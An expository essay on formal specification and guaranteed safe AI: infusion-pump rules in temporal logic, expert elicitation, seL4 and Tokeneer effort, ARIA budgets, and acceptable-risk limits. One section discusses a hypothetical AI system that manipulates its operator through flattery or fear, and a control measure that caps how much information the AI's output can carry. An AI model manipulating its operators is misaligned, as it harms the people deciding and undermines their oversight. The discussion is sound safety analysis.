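The two aims can also conflict. Suppose the limit is 20 ml in four hours and a patient reaches it three hours after treatment begins. Nothing has dropped out of the four-hour window, so at 1 ml an hour the total reaches 21 ml an hour later, and the pump violates `G (dose4 ≤ D)` even though it is working as its designers intended. The expert has to decide whether the pump should exceed the limit slightly, stop completely, or slow down earlier. The formula in the table requires it to slow down earlier. Its trigger `T` is far enough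 below `D` to leave room for both the sensor error and the slow flow.

### From structured English to temporal logic

Few pharmacists or nurses read temporal logic, so engineers often write the requirements in a restricted form of English first. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a free program for doing this. Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe six fields in a FRET sentence: the scope (when the rule applies), the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. A rule for the pump could read:

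`Upon limit_reached Pump shall within 10 seconds satisfy slow`

Here `limit_reached` stands for `measured4 ≥ T` and `slow` for `rate ≤ k`. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic automatically. Following the pattern that Chakraborty and colleagues show for one of their rules, the result would be:

`G ((not limit_reached & X limit_reached) → X F[0,10] slow) & (limit_reached → F[0,10] slow)`

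`X` means "at the next moment". The formula is longer than the one in the table because "upon" refers to the moment a condition becomes true, and the second half covers the case where it is true from the start. FRET's "whenever" would apply the rule at every moment while the condition holds, though a nurse would probably take the two words to mean the same thing.

If the writer leaves the timing field empty, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a pump that slowed down a day after reaching the limit would comply. Four of the 117 distinct rules for the dressing robot had no timing.

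FRET can also check whether a set of rules is realisable, meaning that some system could obey all of them whatever its surroundings do. In the dressing project, this exposed a conflict between a rule that required the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately and others that required it first to gather information in several ways, such as through speech and another channel. Many other failures arose because nobody had specified the robot's starting state. Researchers who tested twelve formal requirements for the part of the generic infusion pump that manages flow found that no system could satisfy them all. The check is valuable because it needs no expert time until it finds a problem, but it finds only contradictions, so it can miss a consistent set of rules that allows an overdose.

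The evidence that restricted English helps is weaker than its popularity among researchers suggests. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of such languages. Most of the approaches had no validation or only a small demonstration, and few had gained users.

### Returning to the expert with cases

Once the formula is written, the engineer can show the expert specific situations that it allows or forbids. The expert can judge these more easily than the formula itself, which people often misread.

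The rule above allows the pump to reach the limit, slow down for one second and then return to full speed. The pump has obeyed the rule because it was slow at some moment within ten seconds and the condition has not become true again since. Any nurse would object to this, and the engineer can then require the pump to stay slow until a clinician restarts it. Another rule, from Kansas State University, lets the background flow differ from the prescription by 0.5 ml an hour. That is 5 per cent for a patient on 10 ml an hour but 50 per cent for a patient on 1 ml an hour, so an expert who had agreed to "half a millilitre" might want to reconsider.

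Cases can also expose slips in the formalisation. The University of Minnesota states in English that the values a clinician programs must never exceed the safe limits in the hospital's database. But the inequality underneath for the number of extra doses is reversed, so it requires the safe maximum to be at most the programmed number. With a safe maximum of four, the formula would accept six doses and reject three. Trying one pair of numbers would have revealed the mistake.

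*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine project in which the industrial partner supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases. Discussion with experts and a study of the tests added another 28 requirements, tripling the list. One of the original requirements was that the controller should meet its "control objectives" when sensors fail, a phrase that means little until an engine specialist says how far the thrust may overshoot and how quickly it must settle. The longer list may still be incomplete, but its growth suggests that the first version of a specification is a poor guide to how much experts still have to say.

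### Why experts struggle

Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they act on it but can't put it into words or don't think it worth mentioning. An experienced nurse may check how a patient is breathing before increasing a dose but never describe this as a rule. The engine requirements named two operating modes without explaining when the controller should switch between them, perhaps because this seemed obvious to whoever wrote them. Guide words and concrete cases help because an engineer who doesn't know the field can't easily ask about something nobody has mentioned.

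Experts may also never have considered the situation. In the Galois essay *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, who plans verification projects for the company's clients, writes that when he asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, clients often reply that they haven't thought about it. They then say the same about the next behaviour that follows from it. Dodds argues that a formal specification requires an overview of the whole system, which its designers usually don't have and don't need for their own work.

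The University of Minnesota's requirements for the pump have a gap of this kind. One requires the pump to stop infusing when it detects an air bubble in the line. Another requires that a connected patient always receive the keep-vein-open flow when infusion is not in progress. Read literally, the second rule makes the pump push the bubble slowly into the patient's vein. Kansas State University avoids this by switching the pump off completely when there is an air bubble. Each of Minnesota's rules is sensible on its own, so an expert who reviewed them one at a time could easily have approved both.

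Existing documents often add to the difficulty. Dodds reports that clients asked for a specification may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the system contradicts the document, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter or that the team changed that part six months ago. The two public pump documents also disagree with each other. When a patient requests an extra dose, Minnesota's pump pauses the background flow, while Kansas State's continues it. Minnesota's document treats reaching the dose limit through too many requests as a high-severity alarm, while Kansas State's gives a low-priority warning when the maximum dose is reached. Kansas State's document also contradicts itself. When the drug container is nearly empty, one passage limits the pump to the background rate and another drops it to the keep-vein-open rate.

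More interviews can fix some of these problems, but a disagreement between documents may reflect a real disagreement between people. In that case, someone with authority has to settle it.

### Systems that nobody can fully specify

Dodds goes further and argues that, outside a few fields, a precise and coherent specification often can't exist. The essay gives five marks of a useful one:

- It uses fairly simple mathematics.
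- People or tools can reason about it easily.
- It has a clear boundary between the system and everything else.
- Designers and users broadly agree on it.
- It changes little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating system cores, the best-known successes of formal verification, do well on all five. The infusion pump does well on some, since its formulas are mostly simple inequalities and a hospital can change a drug's limits without rewriting them. But the harm occurs beyond the needle, where the software cannot observe it, and the two public documents show how incomplete agreement can be. The pump as a whole therefore falls somewhere in the middle, though a single property such as `G (dose4 ≤ D)` comes close to meeting all five.

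The essay's main example is the PDF document format, which proved hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained public standard and many working programs. Galois spent several years formalising it with the PDF Association, the body behind the standard, in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Users blame their PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. In a large collection of real files, the team could classify some as clearly valid and some as clearly malicious, but most were neither. The finished specification matched neither what PDF readers do nor what the team thought they should do, and Dodds sees no clear way to a version that people would accept.

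This is strong evidence that years of skilled work can fail to produce an agreed specification, particularly as it comes from a company that sells formal methods and so has little reason to exaggerate their limits. It is weaker evidence that such specifications "don't exist". The PDF team failed largely because thousands of independent programs already behaved differently and nobody could make them change. A pump manufacturer controls its own software, and a regulator can refuse to approve the device. Someone with that kind of authority can choose one behaviour and make it the correct one, even if the choice is partly arbitrary.

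### Can anyone specify an open-ended harm?

No such authority could easily settle what counts as manipulation. Critics of guaranteed safe AI often cite the example of an AI system that exploits human psychology, perhaps by flattering or frightening an operator into a bad decision. A specification would have to distinguish exploitation from ordinary persuasion, and the world model would have to set limits on how any person might react to any message. The process described above helps little here because HAZOP needs a quantity to combine with "more" or "less", and psychologists have no agreed measure of manipulation that an engineer could put in place of `rate`.

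Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Adding a world model and a specification only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk also criticizes a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, which would take biological knowledge far beyond what anyone has.

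Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that guarantees can be narrow and still useful. They propose them for areas with well-established science, such as power grids and supply chains, where a specification can list states to avoid instead of describing everything people value. They don't propose to specify safe conversation, because they agree that natural language is too open for that. A check on DNA could refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, without having to predict the course of a disease, although it would also block some useful gene therapies.

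They suggest preventing manipulation by never letting the AI system talk to the operator, so nobody has to define manipulation. Suppose the system has to produce a plan, and the verifier accepts it only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system can then either give that plan or decline to answer, so it can convey at most one bit of information. If eight plans were acceptable, its choice between them could convey three bits, which is still far too little to flatter or frighten anyone.

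This is a good reply for tasks of that kind, and it shows that a guarantee can reduce a harm that nobody can specify. But the limit has to cover the whole period of use, since a thousand plans at three bits each could carry a short paragraph. A more serious drawback is that the limit rules out AI systems that advise, teach or negotiate, where manipulation is most likely. Defenders largely accept the objection for those uses. Critics have asked what share of economically valuable work would remain, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. They also complain that supporters point to narrow, well-understood systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of very capable AI when asked why guarantees matter. The complaint is justified whenever someone presents a narrow guarantee as an answer to the general danger.

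There is also comparatively little research on the early stages of building AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted 355 papers by stage of development and found that requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions and testing for the largest.

Separate guarantees don't automatically add up to a joint one, though defenders hope to cover a wide range of uses with many of them. For example, two infusion pumps could give the same patient two different sedatives, each within its own `D`, and the combination could still stop the patient's breathing.

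## How many hours of expert time does a specification take?

Two well-documented software projects each spent a few hundred hours, mostly engineers' time, writing a formal specification. In the dressing-robot project, the researchers spent ten hours with the robot expert, or about four minutes per requirement. That excludes the time the expert spent reviewing the requirements beforehand. If both researchers worked full time throughout the ten weeks of translation, together they spent 80 hours translating for every hour of discussion.

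Any figure for the time a specification takes depends on whose hours it includes, and on whether it covers deciding what the system should do or only writing that down in a formal language.

### What the seL4 totals include

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished proving its C code correct in 2009. People quote at least four figures for the effort, from 12 to 27 person-years.

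*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the most detailed breakdown of expert time. The team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does, and a more detailed executable one derived from a prototype. They then proved that the executable specification allows nothing the abstract one forbids, and that the C code allows nothing the executable one forbids.

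| Work | Person-years | In the 20.5 total | In the 27 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof tools and libraries | 9.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Executable specification | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Proof about the C code | 3.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of an optimised code path | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Security proofs | 4.1 | No | Yes |
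| Proof about the compiled program | 2.0 | No | Yes |

The figure of roughly 27 person-years comes from Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals, which gives no breakdown. It probably covers the 20.5 person-years plus the three later proofs, which add up to 27.0. Neither the 20.5 nor the 27 includes the 2.2 person-years spent designing and programming the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts design, documentation, implementation and verification together at about 25 person-years, and estimates that a repeat would take under ten. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper about a newer operating system built on seL4, counts only about 12 person-years of one-off engineering. In a 2015 reply on the project's mailing list, Toby, from the NICTA team, recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source for such numbers.

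The abstract specification took about four person-months, or about 600 hours at 150 working hours a month. That is less than 2 per cent of the 20.5 person-years, and only 3 per cent if we exclude the general-purpose tools, which other projects can reuse.

The four-month figure probably understates the work of specifying seL4. The designers already knew a lot about what such a kernel should do, because seL4 belongs to an established family of microkernels. Much of the remaining thinking went into the prototype, which took two person-years. After the four months, the first of the two proofs led to some 300 changes in the specification, about half related to bugs and the rest made to simplify the proof. The time for those changes is included in the eight person-years of proof work.

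Later work on the same kernel shows how much specification's share of the effort can vary. To prove that seL4 keeps information confidential, the team had to remove certain open choices from the abstract specification and update the existing proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, more than four times as long as writing the original specification. A separate specification of which components may access which resources took 7.2 person-months, and the proof connecting it to the abstract specification took 17.2, so specification was about 30 per cent of that effort. The team counted these later figures week by week, whereas the four months for the original specification is a rough estimate.

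### Tokeneer, phase by phase

The Tokeneer project is more useful for present purposes because its records separate requirements from specification. The US National Security Agency (NSA) hired the British company Praxis to rebuild part of a system that checks people's fingerprints and smartcards before unlocking a door. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, report 260 person-days of work by three people, all part-time, over a year:

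| Phase | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28.6 | 11% |
| Requirements | 26.0 | 10% |
| System specification | 31.2 | 12% |
| Design of core functions | 39.0 | 15% |
| Core code and proof | 75.4 | 29% |
| System test | 10.4 | 4% |
| Support software and integration | 41.6 | 16% |
| Acceptance | 7.8 | 3% |

Requirements and specification together took 57.2 days, or 22 per cent of the total. The specification was about 100 pages of Z, a notation based on set theory, with explanations in English. Writing the specification alone took roughly two and a half hours a page, assuming eight-hour days.

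The 22 per cent is probably high for this kind of work. Testing took only 4 per cent of the effort because another company, SPRE, did much of it separately. Testing more normally takes 25 per cent at Praxis, and at that level requirements and specification would have fallen to about 17 per cent of the total.

The 260 days cover only the developer's time. SPRE had already separated out the security requirements and written them up. On the customer's side, a few people who knew the system reviewed the Z with one person who was fluent in it, once by telephone. Barnes and colleagues don't give the hours for this review, but they say a customer can learn to read Z adequately in a few days. If five reviewers each needed three days of training, that would add 15 person-days, about half the time it took to write the specification.

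People from Praxis, two other firms and the NSA wrote the paper, so most of them had some stake in the method looking affordable. The paper reports no defects after delivery, though a later summary by AdaCore lists four. Four is still very few for almost 10,000 lines of code, but we can't tell from that whether a shorter specification phase would have left more.

Tokeneer's requirements and specification took about 460 hours, and seL4's abstract specification took a similar amount, about 600. The share was about ten times larger at Tokeneer because the seL4 team did far more proving. Both percentages are therefore poor guides to a new project, especially now that proofs are taking less work. A few hundred hours is a better starting point, at least for a small system whose purpose people already agree on.

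### Where specification ends and proof begins

*Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) is subtitled "Specification is the New Bottleneck", which seems to conflict with a share of 2 per cent. Much of the difference comes from what people count as specification. The paper's approach relies on annotations, formal statements that engineers write next to the code to describe what each part needs and guarantees. A tool then searches for the proof. In one case the paper cites, about 2,500 tokens (words and symbols) of C code needed about 7,700 tokens of annotation.

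Many such annotations exist to help the tool, and no stakeholder would want to read them. The seL4 team expressed much of the same kind of knowledge as intermediate facts to prove, and counted the work as proof. The question of expert time concerns the small set of statements about what people want and how the surroundings behave.

The length of those statements still greatly affects the effort needed to prove them. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, reports that in seL4, effort grows in proportion to proof length, and proof length grows with the square of the property's size. So a property twice as long takes about four times the effort. Splitting one property of size 10 into ten independent properties of size 1 would cut the effort from 100 units to 10, if the system can be divided that way.

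Something similar may apply to the experts' time, though the seL4 data don't cover it. An expert who checks 20 rules for unwanted combinations has 190 pairs to consider, and with 40 rules there are 780. One such pair led to the infusion pump that would push an air bubble into a vein.

### Hazard studies

A hazard study uses more expert time than writing formulas does, because the whole team has to attend. Planning guidance in the chemical industry commonly allows one to three days of HAZOP meetings for a small system and one to three weeks for a large one. A team of six meeting for six hours a day would spend 36 to 108 person-hours on the small system and 180 to 540 on the large one. The leader and note-taker also have to prepare for the meetings and write up the results, which can take longer than the meetings.

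For STPA, the number of questions the team must answer gives a rough estimate of expert time. Suppose a pump has 15 commands and three operating modes, and the team considers four ways each command could be unsafe in each mode, for a total of 180 questions. At five minutes each, these take 15 hours, or 75 person-hours for a team of five. A fourth operating mode would add 25 person-hours. These inputs are only illustrative, and one disputed question could take a whole afternoon.

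It would be wrong to charge all these hours to formal specification, since a manufacturer of pumps or chemicals needs a hazard study anyway.

### Asking experts for probabilities

Some safety specifications and world models need numbers that nobody has measured, such as how often a sensor fails in a flood. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting such numbers from experts and combining their judgements, and it has three well-known versions.

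In Roger Cooke's method, experts answer two sets of questions. The analyst knows the answers to the first set, called seed questions, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a value that they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a median, and a value that they think has a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, out of 20 true answers about one should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest value and the median, nine between the median and the highest value, and one above the highest value.

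The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were right. To calculate it, the analyst compares

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ the share of true answers in each of the four ranges, and pᵢ the share that should be there (5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent). Here are two invented experts with 20 seed questions each:

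| | Below the lowest value | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above the highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0000014 |

Expert B's ranges were far too narrow. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by a score for how informative the ranges are, so that an expert can't do well just by giving enormous ranges. The analyst then uses the products to weight the experts' answers to the real questions. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight, and B would have almost no influence on the result.

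The Sheffield protocol relies on discussion instead of weights. Experts write down their judgements privately, compare them with a facilitator's help, and agree on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss the differences, and revise their estimates privately. The facilitator usually averages the revised estimates.

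Seed questions take up a lot of time. If an expert spends 15 minutes on each of 20 seed questions and ten real ones, five of the seven and a half hours are spent on questions whose answers the analyst already has. A panel of ten would need 75 hours, and the analyst may well need longer than that to find 20 suitable seed questions. How well the test works also depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the real ones. For a new kind of AI system, there may be few past cases to draw them from.

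The largest exercises of this type estimate earthquake hazards for nuclear sites. In 1997 a US committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), set out four levels of study. At level 1, a small team reviews the literature. At levels 3 and 4, experts present and challenge rival models in a series of workshops, and independent reviewers follow the whole process. The Swiss PEGASOS study, at level 4, involved 21 experts and finished in 2004 after several years. A project to refine its results ran until 2013.

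If each of the 21 experts gave 50 working days, a cautious assumption for a study lasting years, the total would be 8,400 hours, not counting organisers and reviewers. That is 14 times the 600 hours that seL4's abstract specification took. The study covers only one part of the world model and doesn't settle how much earthquake risk people should accept.

### What ARIA's money paid for

Guaranteed safe AI has no long record of completed projects, but some budgets are available from the ARIA programme that Ammann now directs. In August 2024, the programme offered £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects in fields such as energy, transport and medicine. The teams were to find out what users needed, elicit requirements, and draft world models and specifications by hand. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of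 teams as nine.

With ten teams, the funding would average £540,000 each for 12 to 15 months. This overstates the price of a specification, because the money also covered datasets, simulators, tests and plans for deploying a product. But ARIA asked for fields in which the main scientific questions were already settled, so a specification in a less well-understood field could cost more.

One of the pilots, SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management), examined how drug companies make and distribute medicines. HASH, the start-up that led the pilot, reports more than a hundred in-depth interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The interviewers wanted to know how operations worked, how people made decisions and which safety criteria were critical. HASH then worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn these processes into mathematical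 models.

Each interview also takes time to arrange, prepare and analyse, so its length matters less than it might seem. At four hours each in total, 80 interviews take 320 hours and 100 take 400. One person could do 320 hours of work in eight weeks, but the interviewing went on much longer. Pickering (2025), in *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*, had findings from just over 35 people by the end of April. Busy managers at 40 companies aren't all free in the same two months. Differences in vocabulary also took up time. In an interview with ARIA (2026), the project's leaders said it could take a while to discover that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

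These interviews also served to find promising products and customers, so not all of the 320 hours were spent on safety. Studying a whole industry is also a much broader task than specifying one pump or one door lock.

ARIA budgeted separately for the choices that only people can make. A call in October 2024, listed under the programme Ammann directs, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, with another £1 million planned for later. It covered methods for groups to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk, ways of bargaining when their preferences can't be reconciled, the governance of AI developers, and the sharing of economic benefits. Dividing the £3.4 million by a number of specifications would make little sense, because it funds research into methods that many projects might use. A further £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business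 Connect's *ARIA*, went to software infrastructure and to tools that help people write and review models and specifications.

### ARIA's changes of direction

In 2026 ARIA cancelled a planned second phase for the applications, in which two to four full-time teams would have shared a little over £8 million and used AI tools to write models and specifications faster. That phase might have allowed a direct comparison with the specifications drafted by hand. The existing pilots could still run to completion, and a few could be extended.

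The first change, in November 2025, concerned machine learning. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop specialised AI for the programme, but stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the then programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without a dedicated team. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select nobody. The £18 million went to tooling instead.

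The second change moved the applications towards cybersecurity. Ammann's programme page again cites the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It describes the need for guaranteed tools as most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann's revised thesis adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. None of these reasons concerns the effort of writing specifications, and saying that it played a part would be speculation.

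The change affects the kind of specification work the programme funds. ARIA's 2024 call had excluded verified software, partly because people already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA also observed that software needs no separate world model, since the specification already contains what is needed. A software project may therefore need less information about physical surroundings than a drug-supply project, but it still needs information about how attackers behave.

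ARIA set aside £20 million for the cybersecurity work and later announced £22 million for eight projects. It expected a typical team of two to four people to receive £2.5–3.5 million, including up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. It also keeps a network of infrastructure operators and other users because their knowledge is "essential to getting specifications right", but the budget doesn't give a cost for their time.

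### A simple cost model

The main inputs fit into one formula:

cost = w × (r × n × h + f + v) × (1 + g × y)

Here *r* is the number of rounds of consultation, *n* is the number of people consulted, and *h* is the hours per person in each round, including preparation and analysis. Formalisation takes *f* hours and review takes *v* hours. People then redo a fraction *g* of the original work every year for *y* years. Each hour costs *w*.

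Suppose one round of 80 interviews takes four hours per interview, or 320 hours in total. Formalisation adds 250 hours, as in the Tokeneer project, and a review by five people for two days each adds 80. The first version then takes 650 hours, which costs £39,000 at £60 an hour. If people redo a fifth of the work every year for ten years, the total triples to 1,950 hours and £117,000.

The £60 hourly rate is an assumption with some basis in the cost of seL4. Klein et al. put that cost at $362 per line of code, for 22.7 person-years of work. For about 8,700 lines, this is roughly $139,000 per person-year, or $77 an hour at 1,800 hours a year. Senior physicians or grid engineers could cost considerably more.

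The next table varies one input at a time, holding the others fixed. The ranges are guesses at realistic values.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 1–3 | £117,000–£232,000 |
| People | 80 | 20–160 | £74,000–£175,000 |
| Hours per person | 4 | 2–8 | £88,000–£175,000 |
| Formalisation | 250 hours | 125–600 | £95,000–£180,000 |
| Review | 80 hours | 40–240 | £110,000–£146,000 |
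| Work redone each year | 20% | 5–50% | £59,000–£234,000 |
| Cost per hour | £60 | £30–£120 | £59,000–£234,000 |

Over ten years, the amount of revision matters as much as the hourly cost, and more than anything else that affects the number of hours. It is also the input with the least evidence. The aircraft engine project's list of requirements tripled before the first version was finished, while a stable standard might go years without a change. For a specification that never needs revision, the interviews would be the largest item, at almost half of the 650 hours.

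Consultation time is the number of rounds multiplied by the number of people and the hours each person spends per round, so doubling all three raises it from 320 hours to 2,560 and the ten-year cost to about £520,000. This could easily happen when a project moves from asking experts for facts to asking stakeholders for agreement, because more people take part, each round takes longer, and more rounds are needed.

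The experts' time can be a small share of the total. If each four-hour interview includes one hour with the interviewee, the 80 professionals contribute 80 of the 650 hours. Paying them double would add only £4,800 to the cost of the first version. The difficulty is more likely to be getting an hour with the right person.

The average for an ARIA pilot, £540,000, would buy 9,000 hours at £60 an hour, about 14 times the 650 hours in the model for a first version. The pilots did much more than write specifications, but a gap this large suggests that 650 hours is too low for a whole industry. The model also leaves out the work of proving the system again after each revision. When the seL4 team redesigned how the kernel chooses which task to run next, re-establishing the proof took nine person-months. The model also excludes the cost of waiting and any harm that a wrong specification causes.

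### Using one property many times

Reuse lowers the cost per system, but only down to a limit. If *m* systems share a property that took 650 hours, and each needs *c* hours for someone to check the assumptions locally, the cost per system is 650/*m* + *c*. With 40 hours for the local check:

| Systems sharing the property | Hours per system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 690 |
| 10 | 105 |
| 100 | 46.5 |
| 1,000 | 40.65 |

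Once about 16 systems share the original work, the local check takes more expert time than each system's share of that work. A manager trying to save time would then be tempted to shorten the check, but it is during the check that somebody might notice that a hospital uses the drug at a different concentration or that the runway floods.

A mistake in a shared property also affects every system that uses it, which makes careful review more worthwhile. Another 200 hours of review would add almost a third to the 650 hours for a single pump, but only two hours per hospital if spread over a hundred hospitals.

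## How do stakeholders agree on how much harm is acceptable?

People who agree with an expert's estimate of a risk can still disagree about how much of it to accept, because they bear different shares of the harm and the cost. A family living next to a reactor faces far more risk from it than a customer 200 miles away who gets the same electricity.

In 1980, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomics proposed two alternative limits on cancer deaths from an accident expected once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. The limit was 100 deaths under a "balanced" policy and 0.1 under one that put more emphasis on risk. The engineers had the same evidence for both, so the thousandfold difference came entirely from the choice of policy. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives this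 example and describes setting such limits as a "predominantly social and political task", separate from the technical work of estimating risks.

AI developers have mostly decided alone how much harm is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never settled on a tolerable level of risk from AI, which leaves developers free to choose their own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the leading companies' thresholds differ in scope and precision and have little justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives at least one developer's framework 0 per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk. A company that decides alone avoids the work of negotiating, but others may dispute its threshold later.

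### Forms of the limit

People can draw an acceptable-harm boundary in several ways, and each leaves them with different things to agree on:

| Form | Example | What people have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum | A yearly risk of death of at most 1 in a million | The number, and whose risk counts |
| Bands | Above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, below 1 in a million broadly acceptable | Two numbers, and how much effort is reasonable between them |
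| Frequency curve | 10 or more deaths at most once in 10,000 years, 100 or more at most once in 100,000 | The height and slope of the curve |
| Cost limit | Spend up to $1,000 to avoid one unit of radiation dose | A price for avoiding harm |
| Relative limit | At most 0.1 per cent more risk than without the system | The baseline and the margin |

A fixed limit on harm is the easiest rule to verify. But once a system is just under the limit, the rule gives its owner no reason to make it safer, even if an improvement would cost almost nothing.

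The British system deals with this problem by sorting risks into bands. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, describes an unacceptable band, a broadly acceptable band and one in between. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, a company with risks in that band has had to adopt a safety measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The example in the table uses the usual British figures for risks to the public. Bands make the first agreement easier because people need to agree only on the extremes, but they leave a hundredfold range to argue about case by case. No verifier can evaluate "reasonably practicable", so anyone writing a formal specification has to settle that argument and replace the phrase with a number.

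The scheme dates from 1988, when it applied only to nuclear power. A consultation on extending it to other industries drew over 150 responses, most of them favourable, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Other industries can therefore reuse the scheme's structure, but perhaps not its numerical limits. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, explains in its tolerability document that limits differ between industries because people accept some risks more readily than others.

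People can also reopen an agreement decades later. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. The taskforce also wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon writes that it proposed a substantively identical test in its own submission. The five-member taskforce took about six months to complete its review, but World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that the government expects to finish the reforms only at the end of 2027. That timetable covers 47 recommendations, so changing one test would take less time.

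Curves are useful because many people worry more about one accident that kills a hundred than about a hundred accidents that each kill one. Ammann's programme has asked researchers for ways to elicit such curves from the public for high-stakes AI. A simple curve has the form

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, C is the limit for accidents that kill anyone, and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens as N grows. If C is 1 in 1,000 and *a* is 1, an accident that kills 100 or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years. If *a* is 2, it may happen at most once in 10 million years. So people who agree on C can still differ by a factor of 100 on how often they would accept such an accident.

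Under a cost limit, stakeholders argue about the price of a life instead of how much risk is tolerable. In 1981, the Atomic Industrial Forum, a US trade association, proposed spending up to $100 to avoid one person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. It equated this with $1 million per life saved. The Commission's draft used $1,000 per person-rem, or $10 million per life by the same conversion.

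A relative limit, such as Ammann's cap on harm compared with doing nothing, often has an uncertain baseline. The Commission's expert advisers compared nuclear plants with coal plants and estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A rule of "no worse than coal" would have had the same twentyfold uncertainty. The advisers proposed an upper limit of 10 cancer deaths, at the strict end of the range.

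### From a yearly limit to a formula

Suppose stakeholders agree that the probability of a system causing a death should be at most one in a million per year. In a version of temporal logic that includes probabilities, the limit could be:

`P≤0.000001 [F[0,8760] death]`

With time in hours, this means that the probability of a death within the next 8,760 hours (one year) is at most one in a million. If the risk is constant, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

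An engineer who applies the hourly figure to every hour makes the limit stricter without consulting anyone, because the yearly formula allows a risky hour if the rest of the year is safer. An infusion pump is probably most dangerous just after a nurse has programmed it, so the choice between the hourly and yearly limits could determine whether the pump passes.

Engineers then usually divide the limit among hazards, because different teams work on them. With ten hazards, an equal share is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If each hazard stays within its share, the probability that at least one occurs stays within the limit even if the hazards are connected, because it can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

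Equal shares are easy to agree on because nobody has to defend them, but they can be wasteful. Suppose nine hazards cost £10,000 each to bring within their shares and the tenth costs £1 million. Giving the tenth half of the total risk allowed might save most of that million, but the other nine shares would each drop from 10 per cent to about 5.6 per cent. The teams responsible for those nine hazards could reasonably object to the extra work, and the people exposed to the tenth could reasonably object to facing five times the risk that equal shares allow.

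The list of hazards can also grow. If somebody discovers an eleventh, the group has to cut the shares of the other ten unless it has kept a reserve. In 1985, the Commission's advisers supported a rule that no single issue should take up more than about 10 per cent of any limit. This prevents one hazard from using the whole allowance, but people still have to decide how much to allow for each of the others.

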